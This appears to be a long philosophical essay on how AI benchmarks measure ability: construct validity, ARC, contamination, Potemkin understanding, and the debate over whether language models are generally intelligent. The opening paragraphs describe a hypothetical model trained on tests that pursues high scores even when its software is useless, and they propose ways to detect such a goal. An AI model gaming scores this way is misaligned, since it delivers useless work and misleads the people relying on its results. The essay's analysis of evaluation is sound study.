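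Shea's claim is less secure when training rather than an instruction produced the goal. Suppose developers reward a model for passing tests, hoping it will learn to write good software, but it learns to pursue high scores even when the software is useless. That goal resembles our taste for sugar. Natural selection gave us the taste because sweet food helped our ancestors survive, and we now indulge it even when it harms us. If the taste for sugar is ours, it isn't clear why the model's pursuit of scores would belong to its developers, who never wanted it.

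To find out whether an agent has a goal like this, researchers would have to check whether the goal persists when the agent's instructions change. They could give it many unrelated tasks, including some where high scores would get in the way of what the user wanted, and see whether it still pursued them. They could also look inside the model for a state that influences its choices across all those tasks. If the goal disappears when the user asks for something else, it was probably only part of the assigned task.

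## What a benchmark score measures

Researchers usually compare language models by running them on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. When a company announces that its new model reasons better than the old one, it usually means that the new model scored higher on benchmarks labeled as reasoning tests. The higher scores might come from better reasoning, but they might also come from memory or a shortcut that happens to work on those questions.

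GSM8K, a popular benchmark, contains over 8,000 primary-school arithmetic problems. In a typical problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the model has to work out how many he has. It gets the point only if its final answer is 190.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a scoring method that together stand in for some ability. GSM8K, for example, uses word problems to stand in for multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so the score is informative only if the word problems are a good substitute for it. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

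### Checking a test of arithmetic

A test has content validity if its questions cover every important part of the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K covers school arithmetic well but general reasoning badly, since none of its problems involves finding the flaw in a political argument or working out who committed a murder.

Convergent validity means that the results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, so models that do well on GSM8K should also do well on other sets of maths problems. Discriminant validity means that the results agree less with tests of different abilities. This is harder to achieve because GSM8K's problems require reading and calculation as well as reasoning. A model that planned every step correctly but multiplied badly would look as if it couldn't reason, so GSM8K's developers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models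 answer with an expression such as 44 + 58 + 2 × 44 and having the scoring software work it out.

A test has predictive validity if its results predict how a model will later do at something else. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care about whether a model can do maths, rather than its score on any particular maths benchmark, because they may want it to file their taxes or teach their children.

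Good predictions alone don't show that a test measures the right thing. An entrance exam might predict university marks mainly because the same parents pay for tutors before the exam and during university.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used a language model to screen the likely candidates, checked the rest by hand, and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each benchmark defined, tested and scored its target ability.

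| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Used human exams or other existing material | 38.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were of abilities whose meaning is disputed. The lack of statistics also makes small differences between scores hard to interpret. On a benchmark with 100 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the difference between that score and another model's 84% may be due to chance.

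These figures measure how often researchers failed to justify their benchmarks, not how often the benchmarks are invalid. They are also somewhat rough, since pairs of experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues concluded that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school maths, but that problems arise when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Whether reasoning tests measure reasoning

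Researchers can check convergent and discriminant validity by giving many models many tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, keeping 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. It grouped the benchmarks by the ability each was supposed to measure and compared the model rankings they produced. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do.

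Tests meant to measure different abilities often don't. Desai and colleagues predicted which questions a model would get right, first assuming that a single ability lay behind a pair of tests, and then that each test had its own. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, assuming two abilities raised the score by only 0.011, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning tests. The method can detect a real difference, though. The score rose by 0.062 when one test measured whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

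How researchers scored the answers also affected the rankings. In a comparison of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether two tests used the same scoring format predicted how closely their rankings agreed about twice as strongly as whether they tested the same ability.

Scores on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the information given. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

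Reasoning and knowledge could still be different abilities that usually improve together. Children who are good at reading also tend to be good at maths, but that doesn't mean reading and maths exams measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out a general ability that might raise scores on every test.

Kearns tried to estimate the abilities behind the scores. Psychologists do this with a factor model, which in its simplest form is

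score of model i on test j = bⱼ × abilityᵢ + error,

where bⱼ is how strongly test j depends on the ability. For language models, the "ability" that comes out of this calculation can turn out to be little more than the model's size. Something similar happens with schoolchildren. Those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure vocabulary. Kearns therefore built a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. It predicted results on new benchmarks better than an existing method that left out measurement error.

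*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports some of Kearns's figures. In an ordinary factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared, and it closely followed the number of parameters. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained part of the agreement between tests, but much of it remained. If bigger models are more capable, removing the effect of size may also remove some real ability.

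Zhu applied similar methods to a leaderboard from July 2026, using release dates instead of model sizes, which companies mostly don't publish for their newest models. The leaderboard analysis covered 96 model versions and twelve benchmarks, including four that imitate paid work. Those four did not form a separate group. But Zhu could predict a model's score on a benchmark slightly better from three factors than from one, at least with the statistical methods that worked best. So the scores had more than one dimension, though one dominated.

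The dominant factor is whatever makes some models do better than others on most tests. That could include better training data or more practice with exam questions, so none of this shows that the factor is intelligence.

### Two formal definitions

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to say exactly what a perfect test would measure. As Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recount, they boiled 70 definitions of intelligence down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2007 they turned this into a formula:

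Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the reward it can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about one millionth. An agent therefore can't get a high score by mastering one complicated game while failing at simple patterns.

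Nobody can calculate this score, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out K for all of them. K also depends on the programming language. Any real test has to use a small sample of environments and weights that somebody chose. The score also depends only on what an agent achieves, so Block's lookup-table machine would get as much credit for an hour of conversation as the person whose replies it copied.

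In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, a developer can give a system almost any skill. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For a given level of skill, and leaving out some weights, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)].

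Generalisation difficulty is how far the tasks go beyond what the system has already met. Suppose two chess players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. The first has shown more intelligence. The lookup-table machine scores zero because its programmers prepared it for every conversation, so it never has to generalise.

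Language models look less intelligent under Chollet's definition than under Legg and Hutter's, because they have read more than a person could in thousands of lifetimes. A model that passes a medical exam after reading every textbook may have shown less intelligence than a student who passes after reading three. But it's difficult to measure how much of that reading a particular answer depends on.

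Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as how well and how reliably a model performs across many tasks. This measure would suit someone who wants to buy a model, but it wouldn't show whether the model had learned the tasks efficiently or been trained extensively on each one.

### ARC

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to test his idea of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The puzzles use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so having read a lot shouldn't help much.

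Most AI systems scored below 20% on the original version until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The winner of that year's competition, which limited how much computing power entrants could use, scored 55.5%. A later network scored 45% with only seven million parameters, far too few for a useful chatbot, so a good score on these puzzles doesn't require general intelligence.

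A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, requires solvers to combine several rules. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in the results released on December 4, 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a good human player:

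score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)².

A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. One that finishes every level in twice as many actions as the person scores only 25%, so a low score doesn't always mean a model couldn't finish the games.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best scores from March and July. The later scores come from Faisal and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, a model can carry only the notes it writes from one move to the next. In the other, software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

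| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, found that the model described each game with logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. The model had to discover the rules while playing, so its performance is much better evidence of what Beckmann and Queloz call fluid understanding than a high score on a history exam would be.

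The score counts only the actions a model takes in the game, though, while Chollet's definition also counts everything it learned before. ARC Prize responds that the games require only basic knowledge that people also have. That removes most of the advantage of broad factual knowledge, but a model can still benefit from having practised on thousands of similar games, and a developer who wants a high score has a strong incentive to provide that practice.

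ARC Prize uses its tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and human learning, and it makes a new version when models catch up with the old one. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Failing a test can show that a model lacks an ability, but passing it can't show that the model has every other ability, so introducing a harder test need not mean moving the goalposts.

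ARC scores also may not predict practical ability. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on the first two versions with people's preferences between chatbots' answers, and found that people didn't always prefer the models with higher scores. But people may prefer an answer for its tone, so this is weak evidence against ARC as a test of reasoning.

### When models take tests made for people

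Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that exams designed for people rely on assumptions that may be false for language models. For example, examiners assume that candidates haven't memorised large parts of the internet. If a model's training data included the questions, a problem researchers call contamination, a high score may show only that the model remembers the answers.

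Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Bean and colleagues report a similar drop when models were given new problems like those in GSM8K. Researchers can reduce contamination by keeping some questions secret or generating new ones for each test.

Keeping a benchmark's problems secret only works if the people with access to them can be trusted not to train models on them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and then used it to advertise a new model without having disclosed the funding. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders had no good way to check.

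A model can also get new questions right for the wrong reason. Dreyfus told a legend about a network that was meant to find tanks but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Mitchell describes a real case from 2018, in which a network was very good at recognising malignant skin lesions in photographs, partly because it had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. Doctors had often placed rulers next to the malignant lesions.

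Researchers can find shortcuts like this by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. A team at Apple added irrelevant information to GSM8K-style problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis Oliver picked on Sunday were smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but a model that has learned to subtract whenever a smaller group comes up might answer 185. All the models they tested did substantially worse with such additions. Those models are now old, and irrelevant details can confuse schoolchildren too. Still, the result shows that the models' original scores overstated how well they could handle problems of this kind.

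*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally why an exam can work for people and fail for machines. An examiner can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept. This is enough for people because they misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

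Mancoridis and colleagues call a small set of questions a keystone if anyone who answers them all correctly must have understood the concept. Let f* be the correct way to apply a concept, F_h the set of ways in which people apply it, and S the keystone. Then

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

If a model can misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, its f is not in F_h and the inference fails. The model might answer every question in S correctly and still apply the concept wrongly elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the verse didn't rhyme.

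Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how often a model that had defined a concept correctly failed to use it.

| Task | Failure rate | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
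| Write an example | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

On the first task, a rate of 1 means that a model did no better than guessing, which gets 50% of answers wrong. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the model's answers were wrong.

The results clearly show that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use a concept. But a correct definition may not show that a person understands a concept either. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy after a lecture and then fail to spot it in a story, which is why teachers also set exercises. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so their failure rates don't show how often current models make such mistakes.

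### When a model fails at something it can do

Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Contamination and shortcuts can produce good performance without the competence it suggests. The opposite also happens, as when a fluent speaker stumbles over her words because she is tired.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started a long argument about which of these explains a model's failures. It tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models that reason before answering did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number. They also reasoned less as they approached that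 number, and giving them the method for solving the puzzle didn't prevent the collapse. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

Critics replied that the test measured something else. The models had to write out every move, and the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs requires 32,767 moves. At five tokens a move, that is more than 160,000 tokens, which the models could not fit in their output. Some of the harder versions of another puzzle, about getting people across a river, had no solution, so no answer could have earned a point. Alex Lawsen reported in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that models could write a short program that solves the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi.

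The length limit doesn't explain all the failures, because models also failed with ten discs, which require only 1,023 moves. Small slips could explain some of those. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of getting all 1,023 right is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36,

and for 32,767 moves the chance is practically zero. So accuracy can collapse even if the model's grasp of the puzzle stays the same. Most people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves. But they would probably do better once somebody gave them the method and plenty of paper, and the models didn't.

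Writing the program doesn't prove competence either. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for programming students, so the solution almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training data. Unfamiliar puzzles would be a better test, and ARC-AGI-3 provides some.

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol did very badly on those games. In the standard setup it was rather like a chess player who has to forget her thoughts after every move and rely on a few notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model, with unchanged parameters, did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long records of play. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

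This doesn't make the standard score wrong. If a model has to decide what to write down, its score partly measures how well it takes notes, which is also a useful skill. But Sol's low score didn't prove that it couldn't work out the rules of a new game.

### Hard questions and easy ones

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a collection of very hard questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%, and later models have scored much higher. Branford and Kraft quote Phan and colleagues as saying that high accuracy would demonstrate "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions". This claim is modest, because much of an expert's work is deciding which questions to ask.

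Easy questions can be informative too, especially if researchers ask them more than once. For example, a model might answer 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% correctly on all five tries.

If the model always failed the same questions and always got the others right, requiring it to be right on every try would not change its score. The drop in its score would mean that many of its errors were on questions it could sometimes answer. Occasional slips would be enough to explain the drop, because a model with a 97% chance of being right on each of five independent tries would get all five right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). But if the wording also changed between tries, some of the errors might come from a real misunderstanding.

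What a score shows also depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes. A model that miscounts the objects in a picture may still reason correctly from the wrong count. Such mistakes are a good reason not to use it to inspect aircraft, but weak evidence that it doesn't understand what people write to it.

Mitchell describes current AI's mix of impressive successes and strange failures as "jagged intelligence". She argues that people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, so we can learn a lot from an exam about abilities it doesn't test, but that this inference often fails for AI. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". She thinks the failures show that any internal models these systems have are unlike ours.

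This is compatible with Zhu's finding that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, because Zhu compared the average scores of different models, while Mitchell is concerned with which questions a single model gets right. The best model on every test could still fail a question that a child can answer, and its average would barely change.

Mitchell is right that we can infer less from a model's benchmark score than from a person's identical score. Her stronger point about internal models depends on failures that may become rarer as models improve. A model whose mistakes are unlike ours may also have a different kind of intelligence. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell herself regards AI as an "alien intelligence" and wants researchers to study it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and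 animals.

Those psychologists can't rely on their subjects to explain themselves, so they design control experiments to rule out simpler explanations for a success. For Oliver's kiwis, a researcher could change the numbers to check that the model hasn't memorised the answer, add the remark about small kiwis to see whether it can ignore irrelevant details, and give it a calculator to separate reasoning from arithmetic. She could also repeat each version several times. If the model still got the answers right, that would be much better evidence that it can solve such problems than a single GSM8K score.

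## How far performance supports a claim of intelligence

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues (two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist) argued that the kind of evidence that convinces us other people are intelligent now applies to language models too. They rejected the response, open to someone who holds the mimicry view, that a model that passes well-designed tests in dozens of subjects has only imitated intelligence very well.

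### From behaviour to intelligence

We decide that a new colleague is intelligent by talking to her and watching her solve problems, without looking inside her head. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. If every street in town is wet in the morning, we conclude that it rained, because rain explains the wet streets better than a thousand leaking pipes would. Likewise, intelligence is usually the best explanation of a long run of sensible answers. Chen and colleagues make roughly this argument.

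1. We credit other people with general intelligence because it best explains how they talk and solve problems.
2. Current language models talk and solve problems at least as well as many of those people.
3. Demanding more of a machine than of a person would be a bias in favour of humans.
4. So if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, in which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. In UC San Diego's account of their comment, Johnson explains that this requires breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within them). It doesn't require perfection or a humanlike way of thinking. Chen and colleagues don't think any single test is decisive, so they sort the evidence into three tiers.

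| Tier | What it includes | Had models reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not claimed |

Chen and colleagues don't require a revolutionary discovery as evidence of general intelligence, because few people ever make one. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for models.

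Some early objections were about wording. Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that the definition compares machines with humans, yet the comment calls it anthropocentric to require motor control, which humans have. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the comment for switching from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". These are reasonable objections to the claim that models have reached the human level, but they matter less to whether models are intelligent at all.

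Chen and colleagues also reject the objection that models need far more examples than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard is as good as one who took one year. The two are equally good at chess, but Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, would say that the faster learner had shown more intelligence. Chen and colleagues' reply therefore works only if intelligence depends on what a system can do now, not on how it learned to do it.

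### Does it matter where the answers came from?

Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that treating people and machines differently need not be a bias. He agrees that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says the inference should take account of everything we know. When a person answers a hard question, we know that a human brain produced the answer, unless she was cheating with a phone. He compares this to judging whether the fruit in a grocery store was grown. A quick look is normally enough, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent a long time making things that only looked like fruit.

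Maudlin is right that a fluent answer from a machine trained on people's answers is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a person, because the machine might be copying. But researchers can also give a language model new problems and examine the network's inner workings, and each test the model passes makes its origin less important.

The comparison with fruit also makes origin seem more important than it may be. A perfect apple assembled in a laboratory would be just as nutritious as a grown one, even though its past means it was not grown. Maudlin needs a separate argument that being intelligent is more like having been grown than like being nutritious.

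He thinks we would have better reason to call a silicon-based alien intelligent than a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved. Gilestro suggests imagining that the same language model, with the same behaviour and inner workings, had arrived in a probe from another planet. He expects that many people would then be readier to call it intelligent. He accepts that a model's history is evidence about it, but asks how much that history can still matter once we have plenty of evidence about its behaviour and mechanisms. The history matters mainly because it makes copying likely, so it should matter less after tests have ruled out copying.

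Another commenter asked Maudlin whether very good performance alone could ever convince him that a machine is intelligent. He said no, because a lookup-table machine could perform just as well without being intelligent. When told that such a table would be bigger than the visible universe, he answered that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller and still produce generally good outputs. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the dispute is about.

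### When engineers know the mechanism

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, he argues, so we have to explain it by intelligence. But engineers know that language models work by "statistical optimization of token prediction", and he thinks this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. He would want evidence that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour before accepting that it had general intelligence.

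Vannacci mainly describes how models are trained. Finding out how a trained model produces a particular answer takes a lot more work, as the experiments on addition and rhyme showed. Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

A complete explanation of the mechanism wouldn't rule out intelligence either. If neuroscientists could trace every step from a question to a person's answer, then by Vannacci's standard we would no longer need intelligence to explain the answer. It would be more natural, though, to say that the neuroscientists had found out how intelligence works. Vannacci could reply that people needn't meet his standard because we got the concept of intelligence from them. But we also apply the concept to octopuses, and we wouldn't stop if biologists worked out exactly how an octopus opens a jar.

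Vannacci's standard is also impossible to meet. If a machine is a physical system, a complete description of its mechanism will always explain its behaviour. So although he says that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, he leaves us no way to recognise it.

### Good answers by other methods

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues rely too much on benchmarks, which developers can train for. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell whether a photograph had people in it, even if they hadn't seen the photograph before. Nobody concluded from this that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. They also cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence.

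The pigeons are a good reason to test a system on tasks very different from those it trained on. The economic estimate is weaker evidence because firms may be slow to change how they work, and many intelligent people add nothing to productivity. Chen and colleagues treat profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not as part of it.

Quattrociocchi and other researchers asked six language models and a group of non-experts to judge how reliable news websites were. According to Gilestro, the models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. The researchers nevertheless described the models as producing an illusion of knowledge because the models relied on associations between words, which Gilestro considers a double standard.

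Quattrociocchi and colleagues emphasise that people often withheld judgment when evidence was thin, while the models gave confident verdicts. This overconfidence is a fault that an accuracy score alone wouldn't reveal, but plenty of intelligent people are overconfident too. The study shows that the models used different methods from people, but they could still have been judging, just as Block's Martians could be intelligent without thinking as we do.

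Chen and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. Feser objects that this definition can't separate intelligence from mimicry, because a perfect mimic would meet it. This is a good objection, but Chen and colleagues don't depend entirely on the definition. They say they would rather work out what intelligence is from examples, such as Einstein, aliens and oracles, than stipulate a definition. They can also treat success at the tasks as evidence of intelligence rather than as its definition. Feser would then have to show that mimicry explains the success better than intelligence does, and for that he needs his argument that physical processing can't amount to thought.

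### The mimicry trap

Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, thinks many critics of machine intelligence are repeating an old mistake, which he calls the mimicry trap. A sceptic decides in advance that a certain kind of being can't have some ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of that ability in anyone else, the sceptic calls it imitation, and so never has to give up the original belief. Calling something imitation can be reasonable, but it becomes a trap when no possible performance could change the sceptic's mind.

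One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was writing accomplished poetry by her early teens. In 1772 Boston printers refused to publish her because they didn't believe an African woman could have written the poems. Eighteen prominent men, including the governor, questioned her and signed a statement that she was the author, which appeared in her book the following year. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced "a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". Some people treated her education as a reason to think she had merely absorbed what she read. Gilestro asks what poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. He stresses that he is comparing only the reasoning in the two cases, and that the wrongs done to Wheatley have no equivalent in disputes about AI.

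His other examples come from research on animals. New Caledonian crows can bend wire into hooks and use one tool to fetch another. Sceptics attributed this to instinct, then to conditioning, then to a narrow adaptation, before most researchers accepted that crows reason about causes. In a 2017 experiment, bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for sugar water. When they tried it themselves, they rolled the closest ball instead of the more distant one the demonstrator had moved, so they had learned more than a sequence of movements to copy.

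Gilestro offers seven tests for telling whether a sceptic is in the trap.

| Test | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | Nothing could |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality unobservable? | The behaviour is right, but some "essence" is missing |
| Ontological precedence | Does the conclusion follow from what the thing is? | The evidence makes no difference |
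| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? | Machines face a stricter one |
| Goal-post | Did the criteria change after a system met them? | Every test stops counting once a machine passes it |
| Mechanism | Is the objection about how, not what? | The process disqualifies any performance |
| Contamination | Does learning count against the system? | Training disqualifies a machine, but school doesn't disqualify a child |

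He thinks a single failure on falsifiability, invisible absence or ontological precedence is enough to show that someone is in the trap. The other warning signs matter only if someone dismisses every result in the same way, because a particular complaint, such as one about leaked questions, may well be correct.

Gilestro challenges sceptics to name in advance a result that they would accept as evidence of intelligence in a machine, as well as in a person or an animal. Gilestro asks them to imagine that language models keep improving as they have over the past five years, and to say, in terms of a test that somebody could run, when they would concede that this was no longer mimicry.

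### Is the demand fair?

Gilestro chose cases in which the sceptics turned out to be wrong. Sceptics have also been right, as with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic. The history shows that people can wrongly dismiss good evidence of intelligence, but not that they are doing so now.

Jefferson also knew that Wheatley was a human being and that human beings write poetry, so he had no good reason to expect her poems to have a different explanation from anyone else's. As Maudlin says, we don't have the same background knowledge about a computer. Crows and bees are better comparisons with a computer because their brains are very different from ours, but they didn't learn to solve problems by reading millions of human solutions.

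Changing the criteria after a machine meets them can be reasonable. Many people once thought that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion. When a machine did it mostly by searching through positions, they learned that chess was a worse test than they had thought. Chen and colleagues complain about hypotheses that "retreat before each new success". Their complaint is fair if a sceptic repeatedly predicts failure, is wrong every time, and never becomes less confident.

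The demand that skeptics name an observation that would change their minds doesn't suit arguments like Searle's and Ross's, which rest on premises about symbols and physical processes. Nobody asks a mathematician what observation would convince her that a whole number is both odd and even. Searle's argument may be unsound, but a critic has to show that by finding the false premise. Gilestro's test of ontological precedence would count against any argument that a certain kind of thing can't think, even a sound one.

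In the discussion on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one sceptical commenter suggested that many people would be less hesitant to call a machine intelligent if it could reliably handle every detail of every non-manual job and social interaction. That standard is testable in principle, but no human being would meet it.

People who believe that machines are intelligent should also have to say what would change their minds, and some could not. Pesce (2026), in *Quacks, Ergo Duck*, argues that the failure of AI evaluations proves that artificial general intelligence exists. He thinks AI is becoming hard to measure for the same reasons that human intelligence is, and therefore must be the same thing. But corruption and happiness are hard to measure too. If passing a test is evidence of intelligence and the breakdown of tests is proof of it, it isn't clear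 what could count against it.

Chen and colleagues are in a better position because they rely on particular achievements. But they explain away many shortcomings, including invented facts, slow learning and the lack of independent goals, usually by pointing out that people have similar faults or that intelligence doesn't require the missing ability. Each reply might be correct, but Chen and colleagues should also say which failures would count against their claim. Mitchell, for instance, asks in The Yale Review how a system that outperforms people on advanced mathematics can sometimes fail at primary-school problems. Gilestro himself thinks we should now ask what failures would justify withdrawing the claim that models are intelligent, but he doesn't name any.

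Someone who believes that machines are intelligent could say, for example, that she would change her mind if models that solved new problems always failed when the problems were reworded, or if they could produce proofs but not use the ideas in them to solve similar problems. Both can be tested, and a teacher would also worry about students who failed in these ways.

### An example with invented numbers

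Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind about two rival explanations:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence under one explanation ÷ its probability under the other).

Suppose you think a model is equally likely to be a memoriser, which can only repeat solutions it has seen, or to have general competence, which lets it work out new ones. The probabilities in the table are invented.

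| Evidence | If competent | If a memoriser | Ratio | Chance that it is competent, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score on leaked questions | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Solution to an obscure open problem | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 67% |
| Solution to a famous open problem | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

A high score is weak evidence of competence if a model that had only memorised its training data would score almost as well. Such a model might solve an obscure open problem, because the solution may be in a paper that nobody noticed, but it has almost no chance of solving a famous one. A competent model would usually fail at the famous problem too, but the strength of the evidence depends only on how much more likely a competent model is to solve it than a memoriser. If a competent model is 1,000 times as likely to solve it, someone who was 1% confident that the model was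 competent should be about 91% confident after it succeeds.

Suppose that a competent model could be either truly intelligent or a perfect mimic that gives exactly the same answers. You start by giving the memoriser a probability of 50%, and intelligence and perfect mimicry 25% each. If the model solves a famous problem, that almost rules out the memoriser, whose probability falls to about 0.1%, and the other two rise to just under 50% each. But further solutions could never make intelligence more likely than perfect mimicry, because both would produce the same solutions.

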